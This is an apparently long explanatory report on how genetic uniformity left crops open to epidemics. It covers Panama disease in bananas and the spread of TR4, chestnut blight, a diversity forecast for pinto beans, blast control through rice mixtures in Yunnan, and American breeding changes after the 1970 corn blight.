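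Growers in Costa Rica and Panama first recognised losses of Gros Michel in 1890, according to *New Geographical Insights of the Latest Expansion of Fusarium oxysporum f.sp. cubense*. Major epidemics followed in the early 1900s. Erwin Smith isolated the fungus from Cuban plants and named it in 1910, and in 1919 E. W. Brandes published conclusive evidence that it caused the disease. The banana companies still had no cure, and they mainly responded by abandoning infested plantations, clearing rainforest elsewhere and planting Gros Michel again.

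The new plantations also became infested. Ordonez, Seidl and colleagues (2015), in *Worse Comes to Worst*, explain that the fungus easily reached the new land in infected planting material. The companies were spreading the disease themselves, by the route Bancroft had described in 1876.

The worst losses came late. Ploetz reports that growers lost 30,000 hectares in the Ulua Valley of Honduras between 1940 and 1960. Within a decade, the disease destroyed entire operations of 4,000 hectares in Suriname and 6,000 hectares around Quepos in Costa Rica. Ploetz puts the total cost up to 1960 at about $400 million, or at least $2.3 billion in 2000 dollars. The estimate includes the cost of establishing plantations but leaves out unemployment, abandoned villages and unrealised income.

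By these figures, the corn blight destroyed more value in one summer than Panama disease did in seventy years, even after adjusting for inflation. But bananas were a main source of export income in many of the countries that grew them. When a company left a valley, residents lost their employer and often the houses, schools and hospitals it ran.

### Why the companies waited

The companies could turn to a banana already known to resist the disease. An early Australian account, which Pegg and colleagues place before work published in 1947, noted that Gros Michel was susceptible and Cavendish resistant.

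Cost was the obstacle to growing Cavendish for export. The fruit damages easily, so companies could not pile the bunches into a ship. Instead, according to Ploetz, workers carry the bunches out of the field on overhead cables to a packing plant, where they cut them into smaller clusters, wash off the latex that oozes from the cuts, spray the fruit with fungicide and pack it in boxes. To switch, a company had to build the cables and packing plants and replant its land. Moving Gros Michel to new ground also required replanting, but the company could keep its ships, its handling methods and a fruit that customers already liked.

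As long as good land was available, each move to new land probably looked cheaper than switching varieties, and Ploetz notes that the Gros Michel trade remained highly profitable for decades. The companies also paid only part of the cost of moving, and workers and governments bore much of the rest. This explanation is inferred from costs and timing, not from company records, but it fits what happened next. By the 1950s, most of the best banana soil was infested and uninfested virgin land was becoming rare. United Fruit hired the plant pathologist R. H. Stover to find ways to manage the disease, and he introduced flooding fields to cleanse the soil. Flooding was not enough to save Gros Michel, and the trade switched to Cavendish during the 1950s and 1960s.

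A gradual disaster like this can be harder to act on than a sudden one. Gros Michel was no more susceptible to Panama disease in 1955 than in 1905, but by 1955 the companies had used up the uninfected land that had let them put off replacing it.

The companies were also lucky that Cavendish was available as a replacement. Ordonez and colleagues write that botanical gardens in the United Kingdom kept Cavendish plants as "interesting specimens", and United Fruit had some in a collection in Honduras. Ploetz thinks that without Cavendish, dependence on Gros Michel would have ended the banana trade.

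Gros Michel survived Panama disease, although people often say it went extinct. The American Society for Microbiology more carefully calls it "commercially extinct", but even this is too strong if it means that nobody sells the fruit. FreshPlaza's *Chiquita completes banana pan-genome for disease-resistant breeding*, a trade report from February 2026, still lists Gros Michel among commercial varieties. Growers can keep a clone going from a few healthy plants in clean soil. The disease ended large Gros Michel plantations because nobody could keep the fungus out of thousands of hectares of susceptible plants for long.

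### A second clone and a new race

Cavendish is a group of closely related clones, such as Grand Nain and Williams. It resisted race 1, the form of the fungus that had ruined Gros Michel, and let the trade grow even larger. But the trade was as uniform as before. Cavendish now makes up more than 99 percent of banana exports, as Gutiérrez (2026) reports in *Chiquita sees banana breakthrough with breedable Cavendish*. Research on the disease also fell sharply because export companies no longer had a reason to pay attention to it.

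Scientists came to regard Cavendish as highly resistant because it had grown for decades in the same soils where Gros Michel had died. This was good evidence of resistance to the strains in those soils, but not to strains that had yet to arrive. The same gap in the evidence misled the American scientists who tested T cytoplasm before race T reached them.

Pegg and colleagues describe a few diseased Cavendish plants in southern Queensland in 1953, before the export trade had finished switching to Cavendish. Fungus from those plants could infect both Cavendish and an Australian favourite called Lady Finger, while fungus from diseased Lady Finger plants could not infect Cavendish, which suggested a different race. When a few more Cavendish plants fell ill in 1976, observers blamed shallow, waterlogged clay. By the early 1980s many plantations in the region had serious outbreaks, and scientists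 recognised the race now called subtropical race 4. The earlier observers were partly right, because this race attacks Cavendish only after cold, drought or waterlogging has weakened it. For the same reason, it posed little threat to plantations in the tropics.

Tropical race 4 (TR4) does not need any such help. It appeared in Taiwan's Cavendish plantations in the late 1960s, but scientists identified it as the cause of the outbreak there only in 1994, according to Ordonez and colleagues, who were surprised at how little the outbreak had alarmed the industry. By 1994, TR4 was destroying new Cavendish plantations in Indonesia and Malaysia.

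Ordonez and colleagues also compared the DNA of TR4 samples from Jordan, Lebanon, Pakistan and the Philippines. The samples differed at only about 0.01 percent of positions, which suggests that a single clone of the fungus had spread to all four countries. One strain that could overcome Cavendish's resistance was enough to cause outbreaks in different places, because people, soil and water carried it to plantations where every plant was susceptible.

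| When | Where TR4 appeared | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s | Taiwan | Ordonez and colleagues |
| 1990s | Indonesia and Malaysia | Ordonez and colleagues |
| 1997 | Northern Territory, Australia | Pegg and colleagues |
| Early 2000s | Mindanao, Philippines | Ordonez and colleagues |
| 2013 to 2015 | Jordan, Lebanon, Pakistan, Mozambique and Oman | Ordonez and colleagues |
| 2015 | North Queensland, Australia | Pegg and colleagues |
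| 2019 | South America | Gutiérrez |
| By June 2021 | Peru | American Society for Microbiology |

The disease has since reached Ecuador, one of the world's largest banana exporters. The Ecuadorian newspaper Diario Correo reported in September 2026 that the country's first case had appeared a year earlier on La Carolina, a seven-hectare farm in the southern province of El Oro. On 14 July 2026 the plant health agency, Agrocalidad, confirmed a second case after finding one plant with symptoms. The second property borders the first (Espinoza Gutiérrez, 2026, *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan*).

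Agrocalidad quarantined the first farm, covered affected ground to stop soil from moving, and trained more than 20,000 people between January and August 2026, in workshops that also covered another banana disease. In late September there were still only two confirmed outbreaks, and *A un año del Fusarium R4T, Ecuador reporta cumplimiento del 96,75%* (Agualongo Cruz, 2026) gave a compliance rate of 96.75 percent on monitored farms. Flooding can still carry infested soil off a compliant farm, though, and growers were expecting heavy rain from El Niño. In November, international specialists were training Ecuadorian teams to diagnose the disease in plants without symptoms, Diario Correo reported. Panama, which still hoped to keep the fungus out, had held a drill in July, according to Newsroom Panama's *Fungus That Threatens Banana Plantations* (2026).

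Ordonez and colleagues argue that any disease control eventually fails in a highly susceptible monoculture. Queensland's experience with quarantine is a little more encouraging. After TR4 was discovered near Tully in 2015, the response included destroying every banana plant on the affected property, and by April 2019 the disease had reached only two more farms, both next door. Quarantine has given the state's growers, who produce more than 90 percent of Australia's bananas, years of extra time. But the disease has kept spreading, as the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2023) acknowledged in an application to the country's food regulator. In the Northern Territory, TR4 had nearly wiped out commercial production.

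It is uncertain how much damage TR4 will eventually do and when the banana trade will have to switch varieties again. *Optimization of a CRISPR-Cas9 in vitro protocol for targeting the SIX9 gene* cites a projection that TR4 will affect about 17 percent of the world's banana land by 2040, with a loss of 36 million tons of fruit worth over $10 billion. Peter Stedman, Chiquita's sustainability director, told Gutiérrez that a global wipeout could take another hundred years or happen within the next decade.

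### The search for a resistant banana

Some wild bananas are resistant to TR4, but it is hard to breed that resistance into a fruit that companies can ship and shoppers will buy, because the Cavendish is almost sterile. Growers in Taiwan instead selected Cavendish variants that arise by chance during tissue culture, but Ordonez and colleagues judged these only partly resistant and not good enough for the market.

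QUT's candidate, QCAV-4, is a Cavendish plant with one added gene, *RGA2*, from a wild Southeast Asian banana. QUT says ordinary Cavendish already has a dormant version of this gene. The working gene lets the plant detect the fungus early and start its defences in time, according to FreshPlaza's *Australia trials GM banana resistant to Panama disease*. In heavily infested soil near Darwin, QCAV-4 plants have survived for more than seven years, compared with about eighteen months for conventional Cavendish.

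Australian regulators approved QCAV-4 for commercial growing and for eating in 2024, making it the first genetically modified banana approved for commercial production anywhere. Farmers are still not growing it on a large scale. Few plants are available, and the Australian Banana Growers' Council has no plans yet to commercialise it. In a 2022 survey by the food regulator, nearly half of respondents were concerned about genetically modified food. James Dale, who helped develop the banana, hopes to see it released in the Northern Territory in 2027. QUT presents it as a safety net for the industry, not a replacement for Australia's present Cavendish.

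The long trial is strong evidence that the gene works against the TR4 in that soil, but weaker evidence that the resistance will last, because QCAV-4 depends on a single gene and the fungus in one trial field has had little opportunity to evolve around it. If growers planted QCAV-4 across millions of hectares, TR4 could overcome the gene, as stem rust overcame the widely planted wheat gene *Sr31*.

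Conventional breeders are further from a finished banana, but they may produce more than one variety. Yelloway, a joint venture of Chiquita and the Dutch company KeyGene, announced a hybrid called Yelloway One in 2024. Wageningen University & Research's *Breakthrough in the fight against devastating banana diseases* (2024) describes it as resistant to both TR4 and black Sigatoka, a leaf disease. Gutiérrez calls it a prototype and says its resistance to black Sigatoka is only partial. In October 2026 the venture announced Yellowdish, which Chiquita's *Yellowdish, The Fertile Cavendish Breeding Line* (2026) describes as fully fertile. Breeders can cross Yellowdish with resistant bananas, which is difficult with ordinary Cavendish. The venture's bananas are not yet in shops. Chiquita hopes to launch resistant ones between 2028 and 2030, according to FreshFruitPortal's *Chiquita eyes 2028-30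 launch for non-GMO, TR4-resistant bananas*.

Other work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the University of Queensland (2026) announced that Andrew Chen and Elizabeth Aitken had located the part of the genome that makes the wild banana Calcutta 4 resistant to the subtropical race. They found it by crossing Calcutta 4 with susceptible bananas. Breeders can use the result, but it does not by itself protect bananas against TR4.

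### How the case differs from corn

The corn blight spread on the wind from southern Florida to Ontario in about six months, while Panama disease took decades to ruin the Gros Michel plantations. The slow spread gave the banana companies time to look for another banana, but it also let them delay, because no single year was bad enough to force a decision across the whole trade. Panama disease was also much harder to get rid of. Corn farmers could plant resistant seed in the same fields the next spring, and cool weather held back the blight even where they didn't plant it. A banana grower with infested soil could wait through any number of good seasons and still lose the next planting of Gros Michel.

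The substitutes were also very different. Corn farmers could keep growing much the same hybrids with normal cytoplasm and sell the grain to the same buyers, while Cavendish was a different fruit that needed packing plants and boxes. The situation with TR4 is worse than in either earlier case because no company has yet sold a resistant banana for export. Pegg and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no commercially acceptable variety was resistant, and QCAV-4 has changed this only in that Australian growers can now legally plant it.

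The corn industry could also tolerate more genetic diversity than the banana industry. Corn buyers generally do not care which hybrid their grain came from. Dozens of hybrids, with or without T cytoplasm, could go into the same silo, so the industry could have kept several kinds of cytoplasm in use without its customers noticing. Banana shoppers see and taste the variety they buy. An exporter that sold two varieties would have to handle, ripen and market each separately, and would lose some of the savings that made bananas cheap.

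That makes a mixed banana trade expensive, but not impossible. Australian shops also sell Lady Finger and a few other bananas, though in much smaller amounts than Cavendish, according to QUT. Yelloway's breeders want new varieties to "diversify production", according to FreshPlaza's *We want to develop new varieties that diversify production*. But Stedman told Gutiérrez that consumers would probably not accept a resistant banana that didn't look or taste like Cavendish. Several resistant varieties could look and taste like Cavendish and still have different resistance genes. If one of them is cheapest to grow and ship, however, exporters will have the same reasons to plant it everywhere that they had with Gros Michel.

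An exporter who planted several banana varieties could still lose most of them to one fungus. TR4 affects about 60 percent of the world's banana varieties, and Lady Finger is susceptible to race 1 and both forms of race 4.

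## Chestnuts, pinto beans and mixed rice: is uniformity the cause?

The corn blight and Panama disease both ruined very uniform crops, but that alone does not prove that uniformity was to blame, because more varied crops might have suffered just as badly. Three other cases test the claim more directly. Chestnut blight nearly wiped out a wild tree that was genetically varied. An American scientist measured the uniformity of dry beans state by state and identified the places most at risk a few years before an epidemic struck them. In southern China, farmers planted thousands of hectares of rice in mixtures, with unmixed plots alongside for comparison.

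### A varied tree with almost no resistance

The American chestnut once grew across more than 800,000 square kilometres of eastern North America. In the late nineteenth century, chestnut seedlings imported from Japan brought a fungus with them. The blight it caused was first noticed at the Bronx Zoo in New York in 1904, and the losses led the United States to pass the Plant Quarantine Act in 1912, according to *Cyto-molecular characterization of rDNA and chromatin composition in the NOR-associated satellite*. By the 1950s the blight had killed about 4.2 billion stems between Mississippi and Maine. *Optimizing genomic selection for blight resistance in American chestnut backcross populations* estimates that 431 million are still alive, but these are seedlings and sprouts from old roots, and the blight nearly always reinfects them before they can produce seed.

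American chestnuts were wild trees that grew from seed. They were not bred to be alike or cloned like the Gros Michel banana. The surviving sprouts still differ in genes that suit them to local climates, and *A genome-guided strategy for climate resilience in American chestnut restoration populations* uses these differences to divide the range into three zones.

Nearly all the trees shared a susceptibility to this fungus. In *Genomic approaches to accelerate American chestnut restoration*, Westbrook, Malukiewicz and colleagues estimated how much resistance trees would pass on to their offspring, on a scale where 0 is the average for susceptible American chestnuts and 100 is the average for resistant Chinese ones. Of 143 purely American trees, only seven scored above 50. Resistance in the wild is probably lower still, because the sample appears to include offspring of the rare large trees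 that had survived the blight.

Chinese chestnuts do catch the disease. In one North American stand, almost every Chinese tree had blight cankers, but *Exploration of a rare population of Chinese chestnut in North America* found no sign that any had died of them. Part of the reason may be chemical. Westbrook and colleagues measured 99 substances in the stems of both species and found that 41 were more concentrated in the Chinese one. One of these, lupeol, was about 22 times as abundant and completely stopped the fungus from growing in the laboratory.

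In the threshold formula, the susceptible share of American chestnuts was close to 1, however much the trees differed in other ways. Even if the seven trees in 143, about 5 percent, had all been fully resistant, the disease would have spread through the forest at nearly full speed.

Most of the work to restore the chestnut therefore brings in resistance from other species. Breeders cross American trees with Chinese ones, aiming for hybrids with 70 to 85 percent American ancestry, but the resistance is hard to transfer because it comes from many genes. Westbrook and colleagues found 17 DNA markers associated with resistance, which together explained only about a quarter of the inherited variation. Another approach adds a wheat gene that breaks down oxalic acid, which the fungus uses to attack the tree. Trees with the gene had 38 percent shorter cankers after a year, but they also grew 22 percent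 more slowly. Breeders are also crossing the American survivors with one another, and one family of seedlings scored 98. So the species had some useful variation, but resistant trees were too rare to protect the rest.

The National Research Council regards the chestnut as an unusual case, since most epidemics of this kind strike crops whose varieties are similar. But variety gave little protection to either the chestnut or the corn of 1970, because nearly every variant had the same weakness. The corn hybrids came from many inbred lines but shared one cytoplasm.

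Corn's weakness came from the T cytoplasm that seed companies put into it, whereas the chestnut's arose without anyone choosing it. A species that has never met a pathogen has not been under pressure to evolve defences against it, and the Council attributes many of the great epidemics to pests that people moved to new regions, including the potato blight that reached Ireland in the 1840s. When the Council wrote in 1993, rubber trees in Africa and Southeast Asia had still escaped the leaf blight of their Amazonian homeland, so their good health was not evidence of resistance, and neither was that of Cavendish bananas before TR4.

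### A forecast for pinto beans

In 1969 and 1970, two kinds of bean, the navy and the pinto, covered 60 percent of the 600,000 hectares of dry beans in the United States. The national inquiry that followed the corn blight warned in 1972 that much of this crop rested on a "dangerously small germplasm base", meaning a narrow stock of breeding material. One of the inquiry's authors, M. W. Adams, then developed a way to compare the danger in different states and published it in 1977. It had three steps:

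1. Adams recorded 36 chemical and agronomic traits for each variety.
2. From these traits, Adams calculated a "genetic distance" between every pair of varieties, using a statistical method that condenses many overlapping measurements into a few independent ones. Varieties with close common ancestors came out close together, which was a good sign that the distances reflected genes.
3. For each state, Adams averaged the distances between its varieties, giving more weight to those that covered more land.

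In its simplest form, such an average is

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of land under varieties i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum runs over every ordered pair. Suppose a state grows two varieties that are 10 units apart. If each covers half the land, D is 5. If one covers 90 percent, D falls to 1.8, although the state still has two varieties. A low average means a homogeneous crop. Adams assumed that a pathogen would need less time to adapt to such a crop and would then spread through it faster.

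Of nine major bean-growing states, Colorado ranked as the most vulnerable and California as the least. The National Research Council names Colorado and Wyoming as the two most at risk. California's low ranking makes biological sense. Its two main classes of common bean, kidneys and pinks, come from separate gene pools, one Andean and one Middle American, according to the Phaseolus Crop Germplasm Committee. Farmers there also grow lima beans, chickpeas and black-eyed peas, which are different species.

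Within five growing seasons of the forecast, a rust fungus spread through the pinto fields of Colorado and Wyoming. Farmers there lost 25 to 50 percent of their yield in 1981 and 1982, and the damage in 1982 alone was $15 million to $20 million.

This forecast was a rare success, but it is only one case. A random pick of two states out of nine would be right one time in 36. But Colorado and Wyoming are neighbours, and rust spores cross state lines, so the result is closer to one correct guess out of nine than to two independent ones. The index also gave no date, and a few years of weather unfavourable to rust could have made the forecast look like a false alarm.

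The index measured general similarity rather than anything specific to rust. This is useful because varieties with recent common ancestors tend to share resistance genes along with other genes. The method would work badly where general similarity does not predict shared susceptibility. A survey of 36 ordinary traits would probably have rated the American chestnut as fairly diverse, and it could easily have missed T cytoplasm, which had little visible effect on a corn plant apart from its pollen. DNA markers measure similarity more precisely, but the National Research Council warns that they cannot predict susceptibility to unknown pests or pathogens either.

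Despite the forecast, most pinto growers kept planting rust-susceptible varieties until the epidemic arrived, and many continued afterwards. Even after a second, lighter epidemic in 1987, susceptible varieties covered 40 percent of the pinto land in Colorado, southwestern Nebraska and northwestern Kansas. The Council does not explain this choice, but it describes a similar one in India, where farmers kept planting a wheat called Sonalika after experts had stopped recommending it because of leaf rust. Sonalika ripened early, had grain of a good colour and fitted well into a year with several crops. Farmers got these benefits every season, but rust might not come in a given season.

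Plant scientists responded more strongly than farmers did. From 1983 the US Department of Agriculture had a pathologist concentrate on bean rust. By 1988 researchers had identified 70 races of the fungus and tested 1,118 samples from the department's bean collection. Breeders released two pinto lines that resist 33 races and carry a second, independent gene that protects against many of the same races.

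### Rice in alternating rows

The chestnut and pinto bean cases are observational, so other differences between places or species could explain part of the result. Field experiments with mixed varieties are better evidence because researchers change the mixture and keep the season and location the same.

The best-known of these experiments took place in Yunnan, in southwestern China, where a cool, wet climate favours a fungal disease called rice blast. Farmers there grew hybrid rice, which was fairly resistant, and glutinous (sticky) rice, which lost about 32 percent of its yield to blast. Farmers who grew susceptible varieties sprayed fungicide three to eight times a season. Zhu Youyong and colleagues reported the experiment in *Nature* in 2000 and described it in more detail in a chapter of *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, eds., 2001).

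The researchers' first design, in 1997, put different varieties in neighbouring fields of about 0.067 hectares each, but it failed because blast was still severe in the fields with susceptible varieties. They had also considered mixing the seed, but farmers disliked the idea. Farmers in a nearby village then changed the design, planting one row of glutinous rice after every four rows of hybrid. Some of them had been doing something similar since about 1983. The researchers adopted this design because it worked so well.

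In 1998 all the rice fields in five townships took part. At 15 survey sites, the researchers divided a field into three plots: the local mixture of glutinous and hybrid rice, the same glutinous variety alone and the same hybrid alone. The mixed plots had hybrid rice at its normal density, plus extra rows of glutinous rice. The researchers measured the percentage of grain-head branches that blast had killed. In 1999 the project expanded to ten townships in two counties, and some farmers planted six rows of hybrid rice for each row of glutinous rice.

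| | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Area in mixtures | 812 hectares | 3,342 hectares |
| Survey sites | 15 | 30 |
| Blast on glutinous rice, compared with growing it alone | 94–99% less severe | Similar to 1998 |
| Blast on hybrid rice, compared with growing it alone | 1–25% less severe | 59% less severe on average |

The results for glutinous rice are very strong. They held for four combinations of varieties, in two seasons and two counties, and in 1999 the farmers did not need to spray the leaves for blast. The true effect may be larger, because the unmixed plots were small and stood beside the mixed ones. Spores from a badly diseased plot of glutinous rice could drift into the mixture and infect it, making mixing look less effective.

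The yield gains are harder to interpret because the mixed fields also had more rice plants. The mixtures produced between 826 and 917 kilograms a hectare more than hybrid rice alone. The magazine Rice Today reported on a 2001 trial in Sichuan province, where drought kept blast low but mixtures still yielded 500 to 1,000 kilograms a hectare more than hybrids alone, about the same gain. Much of the extra rice in Yunnan may therefore have come from the added rows. The mixture in Sichuan also kept glutinous rice upright in a rainstorm that knocked over the glutinous rice growing alone.

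*Rice blast control drives yield benefits from variety mixture in rice* (Song 2024), a later synthesis of 1,255 disease observations from 38 publications, separates the effects of disease and planting better than either trial. Mixing varieties lowered the odds of blast by 68 percent on average, by 80 percent in glutinous rice and by 34 percent in hybrids. Odds are the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease, so if half the plants in an unmixed field are diseased, a 68 percent reduction in odds leaves about 24 percent diseased in the mixture. For glutinous rice, about 17 percent would be diseased. Song's measure differs from the one used in Yunnan, but the results suggest that reductions of 94 percent or more are at the high end of what farmers should expect.

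Song also compared each variety's yield in the mixture with its yield alone. Where there was no blast, a mixed hectare produced 0.92 of a normal hybrid crop plus 0.16 of a normal glutinous crop, or 1.08 crops. Where blast was universal, the figures were 1.06 and 0.30, or 1.36 crops. By this estimate, mixing slightly raises yield even without disease, and most of the benefit at high disease levels comes from controlling blast.

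### Why mixtures slow a disease

C. C. Mundt, a plant pathologist who worked on the Yunnan project, reviews the possible mechanisms in another chapter of the book edited by Mew and colleagues. Researchers generally agree that distance is the most important. In a mixture, plants of the same variety stand further apart, so fewer spores from an infected plant reach another plant that they can infect. The resistant plants in between also act as barriers, since a spore that lands on one of them usually causes no infection.

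The threshold formula can be used to estimate roughly how strong this effect could be. If one row in five is susceptible and spores land evenly across the rows, each round of infection produces a fifth as many new cases per diseased plant as it would in an unmixed field. After two rounds, each glutinous plant has 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 times as many infections, a reduction of 96 percent. This is close to the result in Yunnan, although real spores do not land evenly and the hybrids were not completely resistant. The same reasoning implies that an epidemic's growth rate falls in proportion to the logarithm of the susceptible share, and Mundt cites experiments on several leaf diseases of cereals that confirm this.

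Distance cannot easily explain why the hybrids also had less blast, because they grew as densely in the mixture as alone. The glutinous rows may have caught some spores from the hybrids. Another possibility is induced resistance, in which a spore that fails to infect a plant triggers defences that protect it for a while against spores that could have succeeded. The mixture may also have changed the humidity around the plants. The Yunnan trial did not separate these effects. A plot of widely spaced glutinous rice with no hybrid in between would have shown how much of the benefit came from thinning out the susceptible plants.

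It is less certain that mixtures slow the pathogen's evolution. A mutant that overcomes one resistance gene gains less in a mixture than in a uniform field, because only some of the plants rely on that gene. But a mixture also favors a race that can overcome several resistance genes at once. Mundt reports that limited field observations had found no rapid rise of such races, and that neither models nor experiments had settled the question. Many of the reassuring models are based on the assumption that a fungus becomes less fit with each resistance gene it can overcome, and Mundt doubts that this is consistently true on farms. Because of this risk, the Yunnan researchers looked for new varieties to add.

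The arrangement of the plants also matters. In theory, mixtures protect less when plants of the same variety are clumped together, so randomly mixed seed should work better than rows, and rows better than separate fields. The failure of the field-by-field trial in Yunnan fits this theory. But mixtures often do better across a large region than in small experimental plots, partly because fewer spores blow in from unmixed fields. In East Germany, the largest example, the share of barley land planted with mixtures rose from zero in 1980 to 92 percent in 1990, and the severity of powdery mildew fell from 50 percent to 10 percent. There was no comparison group, so other changes during the decade may have contributed, but the decline was gradual and followed the spread of the mixtures.

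### Evidence available before an epidemic

The rice experiments show that uniformity can make disease much worse. They also show why the chestnut's diversity did not help. A mixture works because its plants respond differently to the same pathogen, which plant pathologists call functional diversity. A European Commission summary of research on wheat stripe rust likewise concludes that mixtures work when their varieties have different resistance backgrounds, and work better when the disease is intense.

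Functional diversity is harder to measure than general diversity, but researchers can get closer to it than Adams did by looking at defence genes. In *Extensive immune receptor repertoire diversity in disease-resistant rice landraces*, Gladieux, van Oosterhout and colleagues (2024) found a great deal of long-standing variation in the immune receptor genes of traditional rice varieties from Yunnan. They suggest that this variation may explain why traditional farming there suffers less disease. Breeders could use such a survey to discover that a set of varieties all depend on the same few receptors, but not to confirm that any of the receptors would detect a fungus from another continent.

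Exposing the plants to the pathogen provides the most direct evidence. Mundt says choosing a useful mixture takes knowledge of the crop and the local pathogens, and substantial field testing. The Yunnan team screened 208 rice varieties using field results and DNA markers related to resistance genes, then selected twenty for new trials.

A plant's resistance to a pathogen that has not yet arrived has to be tested where the pathogen already lives. The weakness of T cytoplasm was apparent in Philippine fields years before it was in American ones, and planting a few American chestnuts in Japan in the 1880s would probably have exposed their weakness too. The National Research Council recommends worldwide monitoring of pests and pathogens for this reason. International breeding centres already had hundreds of collaborators growing the same lines in many countries, but the Council found much less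 information for crops that private companies had traditionally bred, including hybrid corn and bananas.

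## What American breeders changed after 1970

Race T stopped being a problem for corn growers once seed companies returned to detasseling, but other crops might have had a similar weakness that no one had noticed. The National Academy of Sciences set up a committee to find out, which reported its findings in the National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972). Over the next two decades, breeders became quicker at replacing varieties and kept many new ones in reserve. There is much weaker evidence that they made the corn in farmers' fields more diverse.

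### The 1972 inquiry

The committee wanted to know how vulnerable the main American crops' genes made them to epidemics. Its best-known evidence is a table showing how few varieties covered most of each crop's land in 1969. Peas and sweet potatoes were more concentrated than corn. Six inbred lines were used to produce the corn on at least 71 percent of corn land, while two varieties covered 96 percent of pea land and one covered 69 percent of sweet potato land. Even in wheat, nine of 269 varieties covered half the land.

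*The Department of Agriculture Can Minimize the Risk of Potential Crop Failures* (1981), a report by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, reprints the table with a caution about corn. The six lines were inbreds that public institutions had released. Companies crossed them with one another and with private lines, so farmers were growing far more than six hybrids. The table also left out cytoplasm, which had made the 1970 crop vulnerable.

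The committee concluded that vulnerability comes from uniformity and that some American crops were "on this basis highly vulnerable". GAO lists seven recommendations:

- a watchdog system to identify foreign pests and test American crops against them;
- a national committee to monitor crops and the hazards of new farming practices;
- more researchers working on breeding material;
- continued collection and storage of plants from abroad;
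- new varieties that use the helpful genes in those plants;
- collections of parasites for research on resistance;
- some way to soften the economic loss from future epidemics.

Monitoring soon fell behind, and when GAO asked the Department of Agriculture to update the 1969 table, the department could not. Officials said scientists working on the major crops assessed the crops' vulnerability, but GAO saw no current evidence of this. By 1993, according to the National Research Council, the department had stopped recording how much land each variety covered, so nobody could repeat the committee's measurement. Seed companies could work out much of this acreage from their sales, but they kept those figures private.

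### A survey of breeders

The best follow-up came from inside the seed industry. In 1981 Donald Duvick of Pioneer, who had looked into the Philippine reports of corn disease in the 1960s, sent questionnaires to the heads of 125 breeding programs for five crops and received 101 replies. His *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* (1984) combined the replies with crop statistics to compare 1980 with the committee's figures.

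| Crop | Share of land under the six leading varieties, 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 68% | 38% |
| Soybeans | 56% | 42% |
| Wheat | 41% | 38% (1979) |
| Corn (six leading inbred lines) | 71% | 43% |

Concentration fell a good deal in cotton and corn, less in soybeans and hardly at all in wheat. Most of the leading varieties were also new. In 1970 the inbred line B37 was a parent of the hybrids on 26 percent of the corn land. By 1979 the leading line was B73, with 16 percent.

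Duvick also asked breeders how serious genetic vulnerability was in their crops. Among corn breeders, 5 percent called it serious, 32 percent had some concern and 64 percent said it was not serious. The 5 percent is almost certainly one person, because only 23 corn programs replied and the percentages fit 22 answers split one, seven and fourteen. Still, about 85 percent of those Duvick asked responded, so the survey is good evidence that most heads of corn programs were not alarmed.

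Wheat breeders worried more, with a quarter of them calling the problem serious. Duvick thought this might be because rust epidemics had struck American wheat repeatedly over the previous 75 years. All the wheat breeders who called the problem serious worked in public programs. Duvick suggested that public breeders take a longer view, while private breeders were judging from their success against past outbreaks. A company's breeding director may also be reluctant to call the company's own product vulnerable.

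### Protection from outside the field

Duvick predicted that each variety would stay uniform, that farmers would keep choosing a few favourites, and that those favourites would still resemble one another and share ancestors. He nevertheless thought American crops were safer than they looked, because the industry had four other kinds of diversity.

One kind of diversity was diversity in time, the steady replacement of varieties. Breeders put the average life of a successful corn hybrid at seven years, and 76 percent of corn breeders expected it to get shorter. A pathogen that adapts to the currently popular varieties may therefore face different ones a few years later.

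Breeders also used diversity through anticipation. They exchanged news of pests and diseases around the world so they could start breeding for resistance before a disease arrived.

Measured by number of varieties, most of the diversity was in reserve. In 1980, companies and public institutions had 454 corn hybrids on the market, 7,642 in advanced trials and tens of thousands in preliminary trials, along with at least 2,800 well-tested inbred lines. Duvick calculated that crossing 500 of these lines with another 500 would give 124,750 different hybrids. The correct figure is 250,000, since 124,750 is the number of pairs within a single set of 500. Either number overstates the protection if the hybrids share a weakness, as they did in 1970.

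Duvick called the last kind "transportable genetic diversity". In the spring of 1981, rain delayed planting in southern Ohio and Indiana by so many weeks that the usual hybrids could not have ripened before frost. Seed companies moved quick-ripening hybrids south from other regions, and farmers still got a crop.

The reserves had already proved useful against disease. When the new maize chlorotic dwarf virus appeared in the southern Corn Belt, breeders found resistance in high-yielding lines that had some Cuban ancestry. They found resistance to another new viral disease in lines with an Argentine ancestor. Several lines of purely Corn Belt descent were resistant to sorghum downy mildew, which spread to corn in south Texas, while six lines bred from Caribbean and Central American corn were all susceptible. Duvick had expected breeders to need exotic plants for disease resistance and was surprised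 by how often they did not.

Of these measures, only the hybrids already on sale add variety to the fields in a given season, and farmers grew many of those on small areas. The other measures leave the susceptible share of the crop, f in the threshold formula, as high as before when a new disease arrives, but shorten the time it stays high. That can prevent a second bad year but does little for the first, because companies have to grow seed a season ahead and a disease like the blight spreads much faster.

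The 1970 epidemic is a fair test of these four measures. Replacing old inbreds with new ones would not have helped, since companies were converting their new lines to T cytoplasm too. Breeders failed to anticipate the epidemic despite the Philippine reports. Reserves and rapid movement of seed ended the problem, but only after the country had lost much of one harvest.

Iowa's oat growers had spent even longer replacing one uniform crop with another. Browning (1974), in *Diversity*, reports that varieties bred from an oat called Victoria, released in 1942, came to cover 98 percent of the state's 5.3 million acres of oats. They resisted the known rusts and smuts, but a new fungus related to the corn blight fungus attacked them with a toxin specific to Victoria oats. Farmers switched almost at once, from Victoria types on 86 percent of the land in 1947 to types bred from another oat, Bond, on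 95 percent in 1948. This got rid of the new disease, but a new race of rust then overcame the Bond oats, and another race overcame the gene that breeders added next.

In 1957 a rust race appeared that could infect seedlings of every cultivated type of oat that breeders were using for resistance. Browning and colleagues at Iowa State University then turned to multilines, which are mixtures of nearly identical oat lines with different rust-resistance genes. They trapped spores downwind of test plots and found that four multilines released about as few spores as a resistant variety grown alone. By 1974 farmers had been planting multilines on more than half a million acres a year for several years. So American farmers would grow a mixed crop if it ripened evenly and looked uniform.

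### Whether corn became more diverse

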